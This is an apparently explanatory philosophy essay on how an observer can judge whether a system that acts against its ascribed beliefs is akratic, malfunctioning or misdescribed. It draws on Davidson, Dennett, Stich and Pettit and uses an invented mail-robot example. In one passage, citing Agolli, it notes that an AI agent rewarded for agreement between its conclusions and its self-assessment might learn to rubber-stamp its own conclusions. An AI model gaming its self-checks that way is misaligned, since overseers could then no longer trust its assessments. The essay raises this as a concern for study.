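# Akrasia, malfunction or mistaken ascription: judging a system that acts against its ascribed beliefs and desires

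## The three verdicts and an example to judge

People often explain what others do by citing beliefs and desires. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A dog waits at the door because it expects its owner, and a central bank raises interest rates because it expects inflation and wants to prevent it. Philosophers call beliefs and desires *intentional states*, meaning that they are about something (the rain, the owner, prices), not that anyone has them on purpose. An *ascription* is the act of crediting a system with particular intentional states to explain or predict what it does.

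The observer ascribes to the woman the belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry, but she walks past the umbrella stand and goes out without an umbrella. Her behaviour is a *departure*, meaning that it would not be rational given the beliefs and desires that the observer has ascribed. The observer might conclude that she acted against her own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia* or weakness of will. Another possible verdict is *malfunction*, which means that something in her failed to work as it should, as when a brain injury keeps someone from carrying out a movement she has decided on. The third is *mistaken ascription*, which means that the observer was wrong about her beliefs or desires. She may, for example, like walking in the rain. Someone watching from across the street would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

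The same problem comes up with animals, committees and machines, where it is more complicated. Nobody thinks a thermostat can be weak-willed, so a system must have some further feature before akrasia is a possible verdict, and it is not obvious what that feature is.

### Why the verdict matters

What to do next depends on the verdict. If the woman was akratic, she already accepts that she should have taken the umbrella, so an observer can reason with her by reminding her of her own reasons and asking why she ignored them. The observer can also criticise her. Of the three verdicts, only akrasia invites criticism of the system itself, because only an akratic system falls short of a standard it accepts. Aristotle held that people blame incontinence (the traditional English word for akrasia) "not only as a fault but as a kind of vice". Berkich (2006), in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, takes this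 remark as a sign that akratic acts must be intentional.

A malfunction calls for repair. The manufacturer or whoever skipped the maintenance may deserve criticism, but the system does not. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described an "objective attitude" that people take towards those they do not regard as fully responsible. One can talk to such a person and even negotiate, but "you cannot reason with him" (quoted in The Open University's teaching material). If the ascription was mistaken, the system needs no repair, and the only person to criticize is the interpreter, who has to revise her account of it.

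Courts already make some of these distinctions. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that judges attribute a premeditated crime to the offender's free will, but not a sleepwalker's accidental harm, and that they distinguish a competent adult from someone who acts out of compulsion. The right approach can also depend on the task. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of dealing with a chess computer. Its opponent asks what move would be rational given its information and goals (the intentional stance), its redesigner asks what its parts are for (the design stance), and its repairman looks at its physical condition (the physical stance).

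Acting on the wrong verdict can do damage. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes a case about belief rather than action. An AI agent examines a software library and soundly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it finds no particular error. The part of the agent that assesses the agent's reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps believing its conclusion. It now holds a belief that it also believes is unjustified, which epistemologists call epistemic akrasia.

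A rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects would throw away a correct finding in this case. A different agent could appear to have the same conflict because it overlooked a mistake that its self-assessment caught, and its conclusion should be withdrawn. The conflict alone therefore doesn't show whether to correct the conclusion or the self-assessment. Agolli argues that rewarding the agent for making its conclusions and assessments agree doesn't solve this problem, because the agent might simply learn to approve whatever it already concludes.

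### Defining the three verdicts

Most recent discussion of akrasia starts from a definition that Donald Davidson published in 1970. In the lettering that Berkich reproduces, an agent who does *x* acts akratically if and only if:

- (a) the agent does *x* intentionally;
- (b) the agent believes that an alternative, *y*, is open;
- (c) the agent judges that *y* would be better than *x*, all things considered.

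In a later paper, Davidson describes a man who finds a branch on a park path and throws it into a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may stick out of the hedge and still be a danger. He judges that it would be better, all things considered, to stay on the tram, but he gets off, returns to the park and puts the branch back where he found it. His return is akratic because he still thought, as he stepped off the tram, that going back was not worth the trouble. If he had come to think it was, even at the last moment, condition (c) would have failed and going back would have been merely odd.

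Condition (a) excludes accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who decides not to turn on the light over a sleeping baby, then sneezes and hits the switch with a flailing arm. The light goes on against the parent's better judgement, but the parent has not acted akratically.

In condition (c), "all things considered" refers to the agent's own verdict on which option is best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) compares two people. Julie picks the more expensive of two options, perhaps a week in Paris over a week in Peoria, knowing that it costs more. Joseph picks one option although he is convinced that the other is better all things considered. Only Joseph is puzzling, because he went against his overall verdict, or *better judgement*, whereas Julie went against a judgement about price, which was one consideration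 among several. A better judgement need not be wise. Berkich notes that a snap judgement would be enough for Davidson, though not for Aristotle.

Davidson's condition (b) requires only that the agent *believe* an alternative is open, so it would count an addict as akratic even if she could not have resisted the drug, as long as she thought she could. Most people would call that *compulsion*, which is being moved by a desire one could not have resisted, rather than one that one failed to resist. Akrasia, as the philosopher Karyn L. Freedman puts it, involves a failure of control but not an absence of it. A safer definition therefore adds freedom to Davidson's conditions, so that akrasia is acting intentionally and freely against one's better judgement while still holding it. Philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone ever does this since Plato's Socrates denied it.

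A malfunction is the failure of a system, or of one of its parts, to do what it is supposed to do. A system can also perform poorly without malfunctioning. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a simple robot whose one goal is to stand bottles and cups upright on a table. Certain lighting may mislead it about where a bottle is, and it may knock a bottle near the edge onto the floor. Every part could be working to specification when this happens. The problem is then a *design limitation*, since nobody built the robot to cope with that light or that position, and solving it would take a redesign rather than a repair.

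A mistaken ascription is an error by the interpreter, who has credited the system with a belief or desire it lacks or has missed one it has. She can also misjudge how strong a belief or desire is, for instance by noticing that a person cares about money but overestimating how much.

The three verdicts do not all exclude one another. Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual*, separates akrasia from malfunction by definition. For him, an agent is akratic when its intentional states require a certain response, conditions are favourable for giving that response, nothing in the agent or its circumstances is abnormal, and it still fails to respond as required. Malfunctions and ineradicable compulsions both count as abnormal, so they rule akrasia out. (His conception is broader than Davidson's in one respect, since the states can be any beliefs, desires or intentions and need not include a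 judgement about what is best.) Mistaken ascription differs from both because correcting the ascription can make the departure disappear, though it may not disappear completely. An interpreter can be wrong about what a system wants while the system also has a loose wire, and different departures in a series can have different causes.

### Expected utility and the mail robot

Calling a choice a departure presupposes some standard of rational choice. The usual one is expected utility. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The utility of an outcome measures how far it is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives, and its weight is the probability that the act will lead to it. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₙ:

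EU(*a*) = P(*o*₁ given *a*) × U(*o*₁) + … + P(*o*ₙ given *a*) × U(*o*ₙ)

The rational choice is the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where Briggs's article appears, distinguishes the theory's normative use, as an account of how people should choose, from its descriptive use, common in classical economics, as an account of how they do choose. Someone who predicts a system's behaviour from ascribed beliefs and desires relies on both uses, because she works out what the system ought to do given those states and then predicts that it will do it.

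The following case is an invention, numbers included. A robot delivers mail and has two routes to choose from. Its interpreter ascribes to it the aim of delivering, and gives each delivery a utility of 10. She also ascribes beliefs about the routes. Route A has a 90% chance of ending in a delivery and costs 2 units of utility in time and power; route B has a 50% chance and costs 1. The robot pays the cost whether or not the mail arrives, so a trip on A comes out at 8 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, and a trip on B at 9 or −1:

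EU(A) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7

EU(B) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4

Given these beliefs and this aim, the robot should take route A every time. The interpreter watches 40 trials, and a charging station is visible on route B in 12 of them.

| | Robot takes A | Robot takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Charging station visible (12 trials) | 6 | 6 |
| No charging station visible (28 trials) | 28 | 0 |

The six trips on B are the departures, whether or not the mail arrives. Route A fails one time in ten, so over its 34 trips on A the robot would lose three or four deliveries on average, even though it chose correctly each time. Each choice of B lowers expected utility by 3 units, for a total of 18.

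The departures are hardly random. If six departures were equally likely to fall on any of the 40 trials, the chance that all six would fall within the 12 on which the charging station was visible would be about 1 in 4,000. The station evidently has something to do with the departures, but the ascription includes nothing about charging, and its ascribed values for A and B are 7 and 4 whether or not the station is visible. Any explanation also has to be consistent with the six trials on which the station was visible and the robot still took A.

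All three verdicts can supply one:

- **Akrasia:** on the six trials the robot judged A to be the better route, could have taken it, and intentionally went towards the charging station while still holding that judgement.
- **Malfunction:** the robot selected A every time, but signals from the charging station sometimes disrupt its steering and send it down B.
- **Mistaken ascription:** the robot also has the aim of keeping its battery charged, which the interpreter missed, and on the six trials its battery was low enough to make B the better choice.

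The table fits each of these stories equally well, and the interpreter will need evidence of other kinds to choose between them.

### The order of the steps

An interpreter faced with such a case can proceed as follows:

1. Ascribe beliefs and desires, and work out what would be rational given them.
2. Ask whether the system is an agent or only a mechanism that computes choices.
3. Recheck the ascription.
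4. Look for a malfunction.
5. Test for akrasia.

There are three reasons for this order. Asking about agency early can save work, because a system that makes no judgements about what is best cannot act against its better judgement, which rules out akrasia. Rechecking the ascription before doubting the system matches ordinary practice. Dennett observes that when a prediction about someone fails, people first suppose that he did not hear or see something, or that he weighs his goals differently, and only later question his rationality as a whole. Finally, if akrasia requires that nothing in the system is abnormal, as Pettit holds, we have to look for a malfunction before reaching a verdict of akrasia.

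Still, the order of the steps is a convenience. An engineer who can readily run diagnostics may sensibly look for a malfunction first. Later steps can also reopen earlier ones. Suppose the search for a fault turns up a damaged sensor that has been feeding the robot false readings about route A. Then the robot never had the beliefs about A that the interpreter ascribed to it, and she must return to the first step and ascribe new probabilities. Or suppose she tests for akrasia and finds no sign that the robot ever judged A to be better overall. She may have ascribed a judgement that it did not make on those six trials, or the robot may make no such judgements at all, which returns her to the question of whether it is an agent.

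## Ascribing beliefs and desires, and how much irrationality an ascription can survive

Anyone who tries to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour faces a circularity. Dennett gives the example of a man standing under a tree. An observer takes this to show that he believes it is raining, but it shows that only if he wants to stay dry. It is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes that the tree will shelter him. Dennett points out that even if the observer asks him, his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell her the truth.

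Observers escape the circle by assuming something about the system's beliefs and desires before it acts. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes an interpreter who treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. She then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

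An interpreter should ascribe to a system every true belief that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A person in a room does not usually know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, though she could easily count them, because it does not affect anything she cares about. But if she watched someone load a gun, nobody will accept that she did not know it was loaded. The interpreter starts with desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes will help it get them.

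She can also ascribe false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but she must then explain how the system came by them. Her explanation of a false belief will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

The method works without language. Anyone can predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go towards the cheese. Where there is language, the interpreter can also apply the method to speech. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines someone who does not yet know a speaker's language but notices that he accepts a certain sentence when the coffee is ready and rejects it when it isn't. She guesses that the sentence means that the coffee is ready. Her guess relies on the speaker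 usually being right about whether the coffee is ready.

### Three ways of predicting a chess computer

Dennett calls this method the intentional stance and uses a chess computer to contrast it with the design stance and the physical stance. Someone who takes the design stance predicts the computer's next move by following the instructions in its program. She can treat the computer as a set of strategy generators and consequence testers, of multipliers and dividers, or of transistors, but at every level of detail she assumes that each part works as designed. Someone who takes the physical stance does not assume this and works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Predicting a chess move that way would take an absurd amount of calculation, but it is easy to predict that an unplugged computer will not reply. According to Dennett, only the physical stance allows anyone to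 predict a malfunction, unless the designers built the machine to fail after a certain time.

An opponent at the board can use neither method. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program. So the opponent looks for the rational move given the information she thinks the computer has, which may include facts about her. If she thinks it has a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, she may expect a different move than she otherwise would.

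Each stance adds an assumption, and so another way for the prediction to fail. The design stance adds the assumption that nothing has broken, and the intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good enough to find the rational move. An intentional prediction can therefore fail because a part has broken, or because the design can't find the rational move even with every part working. The interpreter may also have been wrong about the computer's goals or information. Or she may have been right about both but misjudged which move was rational, because she is worse at chess than the computer. This last possibility is easy to forget, since nothing is wrong with either the system or the ascription. In the mail robot's case, the interpreter would have made an arithmetical error in working out the expected utilities of routes A and B.

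None of this requires the computer to *really* have beliefs. Dennett is content to call what the opponent ascribes "Intentional whatnots", because her predictions are the same whatever she calls them.

### What to adjust first when a prediction fails

According to Dennett, people repair a failed ascription by first revising their view of the system's information or goals. They question its rationality last because they presume it so firmly. In extreme cases they give up the intentional stance altogether and rely on patterns they have noticed in how someone responds. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion. The attendant handles the patient skilfully, but this is nothing like the way people ordinarily deal with each other.

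The mail robot's interpreter could make B the better choice by changing only the robot's belief about route A, but she would have to lower its believed probability of success from 90% to below 60%. If she changed only the value of a delivery, she would have to lower it from 10 to below 2.5. Both corrections are large, and each would have to apply on the six trials when the robot took B and on none of the 34 when it took A. The size of the correction is some guide to how far the interpreter is straining to keep the robot rational.

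The interpreter has good reason to give up the assumption of rationality last. She can change a belief or a goal and still use the others to work out a new prediction, but unless she assumes that the robot acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals, she can't predict what it will do from any of them.

### Why ascription might presuppose rationality

Dennett uses this reason to argue that ascribing beliefs already assumes rationality. Suppose the mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. These beliefs help us predict where the mouse will go only if it puts them together. If it could hold both and still do something "utterly stupid", the ascription would be compatible with every movement it might make. An interpreter who ascribes beliefs to a system must therefore also ascribe the beliefs that follow from them.

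Dennett knows that no actual system is perfectly rational, and he lets the interpreter make exceptions. If a creature makes the mouse's inference, *modus ponens* (from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", infer *q*), about some subjects but not others, the interpreter can replace the general rule with a list of narrower ones. As the list grows, predicting from it becomes more cumbersome. Eventually she is describing how the creature works rather than what it would be reasonable for it to do, and so has moved to the design stance.

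Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by asking what gives a belief its content. He builds on the *principle of charity*, which W. V. Quine proposed in 1960 as advice to translators. A translation that makes speakers assert obvious absurdities is probably wrong. Davidson extends this advice to ascribing beliefs and desires. An interpreter who starts from nothing has to work out what a person means, believes and wants all at the same time, and Davidson says this leaves "too many unknowns for the number of equations". She can make progress only by assuming that the person's basic beliefs and values are much like her own, then revising this assumption as evidence accumulates.

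Davidson thinks the interpreter has no choice about this, because nobody can have a belief without having many others. Nobody can think that a piece of ice is melting, for example, without having many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and has something to do with water. If the interpreter declines to ascribe enough of these beliefs, she no longer has grounds for saying that the thought is about ice.

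Davidson calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" because two of a person's beliefs can conflict only if each has a definite content, and each gets its content from many sound connections to the person's other attitudes. The irrationality that puzzles him is inconsistency among one person's attitudes, as in akrasia, rather than behavior that other people find foolish. A climber who attempts Everest without oxygen may have weighed the dangers against his ambitions, and someone who doesn't know that squaring the circle is impossible can sensibly try to do it. Davidson says only that the amount of inconsistency an interpreter can accept is a matter of degree, and he sets no limit.

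Neither argument shows that believers must be perfectly rational. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who reject the whole approach, imagine a creature that believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but then believes *q* only 87% of the time. They point out that ascribing beliefs to it would still have some predictive value. That value depends on how long the reasoning is. If each step succeeds independently with a probability of 0.87, the creature will complete a chain of two steps about 76% of the time and a chain of five steps about half the time. An interpreter could predict its simple inferences fairly well and its long ones badly, much as with people. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, likewise argues that an agent can be imperfect at drawing conclusions.

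### The lemonade stand, the engineer and the functionary

*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) is the best-known attack on Dennett's view. Stich imagines that a boy selling lemonade gives him the wrong change. His first thought is that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents (an adjustment to his information) or wants to keep the 2 cents (an adjustment to his goals). We likewise assume a mistake in reasoning when people give wrong answers to the difficult puzzles that psychologists use to study reasoning. In such cases we start with the explanation that Dennett puts last.

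Stich thinks we could hardly get on with each other without explaining some actions by mistaken beliefs or irrational desires. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have miscalculated, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Desires can be irrational too. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he stares at a chocolate bar at the checkout for a minute, then buys it and eats it. If believers were by definition ideally rational, nobody could explain these mistakes by ascribing beliefs and desires to the people who make them. Psychologists who study errors of reasoning would be studying something that made no sense.

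Two further cases show that people do not treat all lapses alike. Oscar is a factory engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. He lets an operation go ahead, and there is an explosion. An expert tells the inquiry that Oscar's data logically entailed a certain equation, which any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a sign of trouble. Oscar replies that nobody knew at the time that the data entailed it, because a professor at Cambridge proved the necessary theorem only six months later. He failed to believe something that followed from his beliefs, but he has a good excuse.

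Otto has a humbler job at the same sort of place. He has to memorise a list of instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. Perhaps he was asleep, or never learned the list, or had some sinister motive. But suppose he says that he knew the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this excuse or even find it easy to understand. With Otto, people do look for hidden beliefs and motives first, as Dennett says.

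Oscar and Otto both fall short of perfect rationality, so that standard cannot explain why we treat them differently. Stich's explanation is that we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. This seems right, and it means that before applying Dennett's order of repair, an interpreter should ask whether systems of this kind commonly make this mistake. If they do, she can suspect the reasoning straight away; otherwise she should check the system's information and goals first.

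### A hard line and a soft line

Stich finds two answers to such cases in Dennett's writings. On the *hard line*, believers are ideally rational, and people come close enough to the ideal for the intentional stance to work. When they fall short, the interpreter cannot coherently describe them in terms of beliefs and has to move to the design or physical stance. Stich replies that there is nothing incoherent about describing a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

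Stich points out that natural selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. This is an objection to a defence that a proponent of the hard line might offer, that selection favours creatures with true beliefs and rational ways of forming them, so departures from the ideal should be rare. An animal that falls ill after eating one food and then avoids everything similar will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it will do very well where there is plenty of other food. An invalid method of reasoning can also give the right answer in a creature's usual surroundings. Defining rationality as whatever selection favours would not help, because the interpreter would then have to study a creature's physiology and environment before she could predict anything, which the intentional stance was meant to spare her.

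On the *soft line*, the interpreter can use a range of less than ideal models, each with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and observe which one fits. Stich prefers this, but Dennett had expressed doubts about it in 1971. Suppose the average game in a large group of poor chess players contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. Dennett holds that these people are playing chess and getting away with breaking its rules, not playing a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that allows three illegal moves. In the same way, a person who refuses to accept what follows from his own beliefs is open to criticism, however common the failing.

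The analogy is too weak to support Dennett's argument because it shows only that common errors are still errors, which Stich never denied. An interpreter can judge the lemonade seller by the ordinary rules of arithmetic and still predict that he will sometimes break them.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett answered Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He accepts that Oscar's case is a good one. He uses "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, and treats logic and decision theory as useful but not final guides to what deserves it. He declines to define rationality, and rejects equating it with believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Oscar can therefore count as rational even though he missed a consequence of his data. Dennett also rejects equating rationality with perfect consistency, because a system that made rooting out contradictions its main aim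 would have little capacity left for anything else.

He also fills in the details of the lemonade stand. The sign says 12 cents a glass, Stich hands over a quarter, and the boy gives him a dime and a penny. When Stich points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised, to blush and apologise, and to hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed he had given the right change, and an apology because we think he does not want to cheat. We also suppose he knows that 25 minus 12 is 13. So even someone who says the boy is bad at sums relies on a large set of beliefs and desires that fit together.

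It is much less clear what the boy believed when he made the mistake. He may have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he was holding three pennies, or nothing so definite. On Dennett's view, there need not be a correct answer in terms of beliefs, and explaining the mistake requires taking the design stance and looking at how the boy does arithmetic.

This is a good defence of the claim that we recognise errors only against a background of rationality. But the order of repair still misdescribes what people do, because their first guess is that the boy is bad at sums. Dennett's decision to leave rationality undefined also creates a problem. Stich had complained that we often don't know what it means to say that a creature *ought* to have a belief, for example whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. Using "rational" as a general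 term of approval does not settle the question.

### Asking what one would think in the system's place

Grandy (1973), in *Reference, meaning, and belief*, proposed another way to ascribe beliefs and desires, the *principle of humanity*. The interpreter ascribes those she supposes she would have in the other's circumstances. Unlike the principle of charity, which at its simplest favours ascribing true beliefs, this principle also favours ascribing false ones where the mistake is natural. If someone who knows nothing about refraction sees a straight stick standing half in water, the interpreter should expect him to think it is bent, because she would think so in his place.

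Stich's own theory belongs to this family. On his account, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining" and mean it. The similarity depends partly on what he would infer from that state. Stich concludes that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal of rationality. Because we take ourselves to be more or less rational, we struggle to ascribe beliefs to someone who is extremely irrational. But we also know our own weaknesses, so we can still ascribe beliefs to someone who gets a sum wrong.

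Fodor and Lepore object that this makes what a person can believe depend on what the interpreter can say. They imagine a three-year-old who hears his father discussing the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. The child may think, correctly, that his father has beliefs about it that the child himself does not understand and could not express. If ascribing a belief meant saying that someone is in a state that would lead *me* to say a certain thing, the child's thought would contradict itself.

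The objection is strong against any theory that *defines* belief by comparison with the interpreter, but it does little harm to the principle of humanity as a rule of thumb for where to begin. That rule helps less, though, the less the system resembles the interpreter. She has some idea what she would think at the lemonade stand. To say what she would think if she were a mail robot, she has to work out what its sensors detect and what it would be sensible to do with that information, and she is then following the recipe in *True Believers*. Stich accepts that his method does not cover the exotic and the insane, a limit that matters more for animals and machines than for neighbours.

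### Whether the assumption changes the verdict

Fodor and Lepore deny that an interpreter needs to assume rationality. If a chess player reliably falls for the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, his opponent can predict that he will fall for it again without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Anyone can predict that the moon will look larger to a stranger when it is near the horizon, although psychologists are unsure why it does. Fodor and Lepore expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy reliably brings it, and they infer from his reliability that he probably has good reasons for doing so. On their view, we discover that people are mostly rational by observing them.

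For most departures it makes little difference who is right. An interpreter who drops the assumption still wants ascriptions that help her predict behavior, and calling a system irrational hardly does that. The mail robot's interpreter has no idea what it will do on trial 41 if she says only that it is irrational, but she has some idea if she says that it heads for the charging station on about half the trials when it can see one. She will therefore still look for missing information and overlooked goals before she settles for irrationality. Dropping the assumption does allow her to ascribe an irrational habit when it is regular enough to predict from.

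On the hard line, a system that judges A to be better and intentionally takes B has no coherent description in terms of beliefs and desires. The interpreter would have to move to the design stance, where she could find a malfunction or a design limitation, but akrasia would be ruled out before anyone had looked at the evidence. On Stich's view, she can say that Smith knew what the chocolate would do to him, judged it better to leave it alone and ate it anyway. Davidson also allows this, provided that most of Smith's other attitudes make sense. Dennett's own reply to Stich no longer treats rationality as perfect consistency, so there is little reason to accept so strict a standard.

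### Too much charity and too little

An interpreter who is determined to find a system rational can always succeed. She can credit the mail robot with a separate desire to take route B on each of the six trials when it did so. This ascription fits all 40 trials, but she can't use it to predict the next one. A good fit proves little, because behaviour always fits more than one ascription. If she explains every failure by ascribing another desire, she will never judge any system to be akratic or broken.

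Interpreting someone's behaviour as rational can require ascribing very bad motives to him. The lemonade seller would be a cheat, and Otto would have wanted the people in the building to come to harm. The best protection against ascribing such motives wrongly is to require the kind of account Dennett asks for when someone ascribes a strange desire, which explains how the system came to have the desire and where else it shows. A sinister motive would be believable if Otto had quarrelled with his employers and taken out insurance on the building. If the only evidence for the motive is the failure it is supposed to explain, the interpreter should drop it.

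The opposite mistake is to withdraw an ascribed belief whenever the system fails to act on it. Withdrawal is sometimes justified. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and Dennett notes that we say it "believes" this is its mother only in scare quotes, because we hedge more when behaviour is less adaptable. But an interpreter who withdrew a belief at every failure would soon have none left for the behaviour to conflict with. If she concluded, just because the mail robot took route B, that it did not judge route A to be better, she would rule out akrasia without testing for it. The robot also took A on 34 trials, six of them with the charging station in view, which gives her reason to keep the ascription until she has better evidence against it.

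## Deciding whether the system is an agent or only a mechanism

The mail robot's interpreter has reason to keep ascribing to it the judgement that route A is better than route B. But the robot can be akratic only if it is an agent rather than a mechanism that merely computes choices.

Showing that the robot maximises expected utility would not be enough to show that it is an agent. A *decision-theoretic system* is one whose choices an observer can describe as maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities, and almost anything qualifies. If the observer gives every outcome the same utility, every option maximises expected utility, so the description fits a rock as well as a chess champion. Using more sensible utilities does not help much, because a spreadsheet can calculate that route A is worth 7 and route B is worth 4 without wanting the mail to arrive.

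### Purposes and representations

Pettit gives a more demanding account in *The Reality of Group Agents* (2009), which considers whether a group of people can be an agent in its own right. For him, an agent has purposes and represents its surroundings, and its behaviour promotes those purposes in line with those representations. It must do this across a range of possible situations, not only the ones it actually meets.

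Pettit's example of a robot that stands bottles upright shows why possible situations matter. A machine that swings its arm along a fixed path might happen to right the only bottle on the table. If the bottle had been a little further to the left, the arm would have missed it, whereas a robot with the purpose of righting bottles would have reached further. Pettit points out that such a robot must register the details of each scene. What it perceives has to change its internal state, and that state has to guide its movement.

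### What else an agent might need

Some philosophers think that the material matters too. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses *organicism* for the view that only a living organism can have a mind comparable to ours, even if a robot's artificial brain runs the same algorithms. Pelczar quotes the philosopher Ned Block's 2022 remark that the only systems we are sure are sentient turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back again, and that it would be foolish to suppose this is unimportant. This conversion may well matter to whether a machine feels anything, but it is much less clear why its absence should stop a machine from acting on what it represents.

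A more common view, according to Pelczar, is that the processing between input and output must be organised in the right way, whatever material carries it out. Other philosophers have required consciousness. John Searle, for example, held that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

Davidson held that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, because it must understand that its own beliefs could be wrong. He concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs. This would exclude Dennett's mouse, even if its movements are easy to predict.

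Pettit proposes a compromise. The mouse is an agent because it pursues purposes according to its representations, but some agents can also think about their own beliefs and purposes and recognise when they have failed to live up to them. A dog that digs for a bone in the wrong place may try somewhere else, while its owner, looking for her keys, can also think that she ought to have remembered where she put them.

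The compromise avoids arguing over which systems to call "agents", while still drawing the distinction that the verdicts require. An akratic system must accept the standard it falls short of, and a system that cannot recognise its failures as failures does not accept a standard in that sense, however well it pursues its purposes.

### Pettit's tests for a pattern with gaps

No actual agent promotes its purposes every time, so an interpreter needs a way to tell an agent that sometimes fails from a mechanism that sometimes happens to do the right thing. Pettit suggests three tests.

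One test is whether the departures have systematic sources. If a person makes mistakes when she is tired or the light is bad, we can say what she would have done otherwise, and so we can still see what she was trying to do. Random failures leave less reason to think she was trying to do anything in particular. The mail robot does well on this test because all six of its departures happened when it could see the charging station. However, a steering fault that the station triggers would be just as systematic, so the test supports treating the robot as an agent but doesn't favour akrasia over malfunction.

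Pettit also requires the pattern to survive changes of context. His example of failure is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The inspection looks like sensible caution, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the usual story, she will do this every time he moves the cricket.

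Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, but Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to observations that the French naturalist Henri Fabre published in 1879, and found that the experimental results do not support the story's clear message. Fabre himself found a colony whose wasps gave up the routine after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Pettit's test is still good, since a creature that really repeated the inspection forever would not be inspecting the burrow to protect its eggs. But an interpreter should apply the test to a creature's behaviour generally, because a wasp that is stuck in one routine may still be flexible when she hunts.

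The thermostat fails the remaining test, which is that different inner states should be able to produce the same pattern. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. The same thing happens inside it every time the room gets cold, so "it thinks the room is cold" is only another way of saying that the strip has bent. A person who wants a warm room might close a window, light a fire or ask someone to turn up the heating. These involve different thoughts and movements, but they share her desire for warmth and lead to the same result.

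### One explanation for many episodes

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) similarly thinks that the many people outraged by Dennett's willingness to take the intentional stance towards thermostats were right to object. He explains why with a *unity condition*. Chemistry and physics give deeper and more precise explanations than beliefs and desires do, so an interpreter is entitled to ascribe beliefs and desires only if they bring together episodes that have nothing simpler in common.

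Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. It gets food this way, but one stimulus and one movement account for everything it does, so we can explain its behavior without saying that it wants food. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills, depending on what it smells or hears. These cases have in common only that the animal can get food and moves in a way that tends to provide it. An observer who knows that the animal wants food can predict that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*, which she could not predict from a list of triggers.

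She also needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Suppose the animal now has to dig for its food, which nobody has seen it do. If it has so many ways of getting food only by coincidence, its earlier successes are no evidence that it will dig. Bennett suggests two ways it might not be a coincidence. Natural selection may have preserved these mechanisms because they fed the animal's ancestors, or the animal may be able to learn what gets it food.

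The unity condition also helps us tell when a system has made a mistake, and without mistakes there would be no departures to judge. Suppose an animal snaps at flies, and sometimes at bits of bark that the wind blows past. It may believe the bark is a fly, or it may believe only that it is catching something small and dark, in which case it is always right. Bennett would look at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in other ways too but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies and took the bark by mistake.

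Dennett raised the same problem with a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and a Panamanian coin, and suggested that its owners' wishes determine which coins it accepts in error. Bennett replies that the machine is too simple for the question to matter, since it does nothing to get coins. We can deny that it makes errors without casting doubt on whether animals do.

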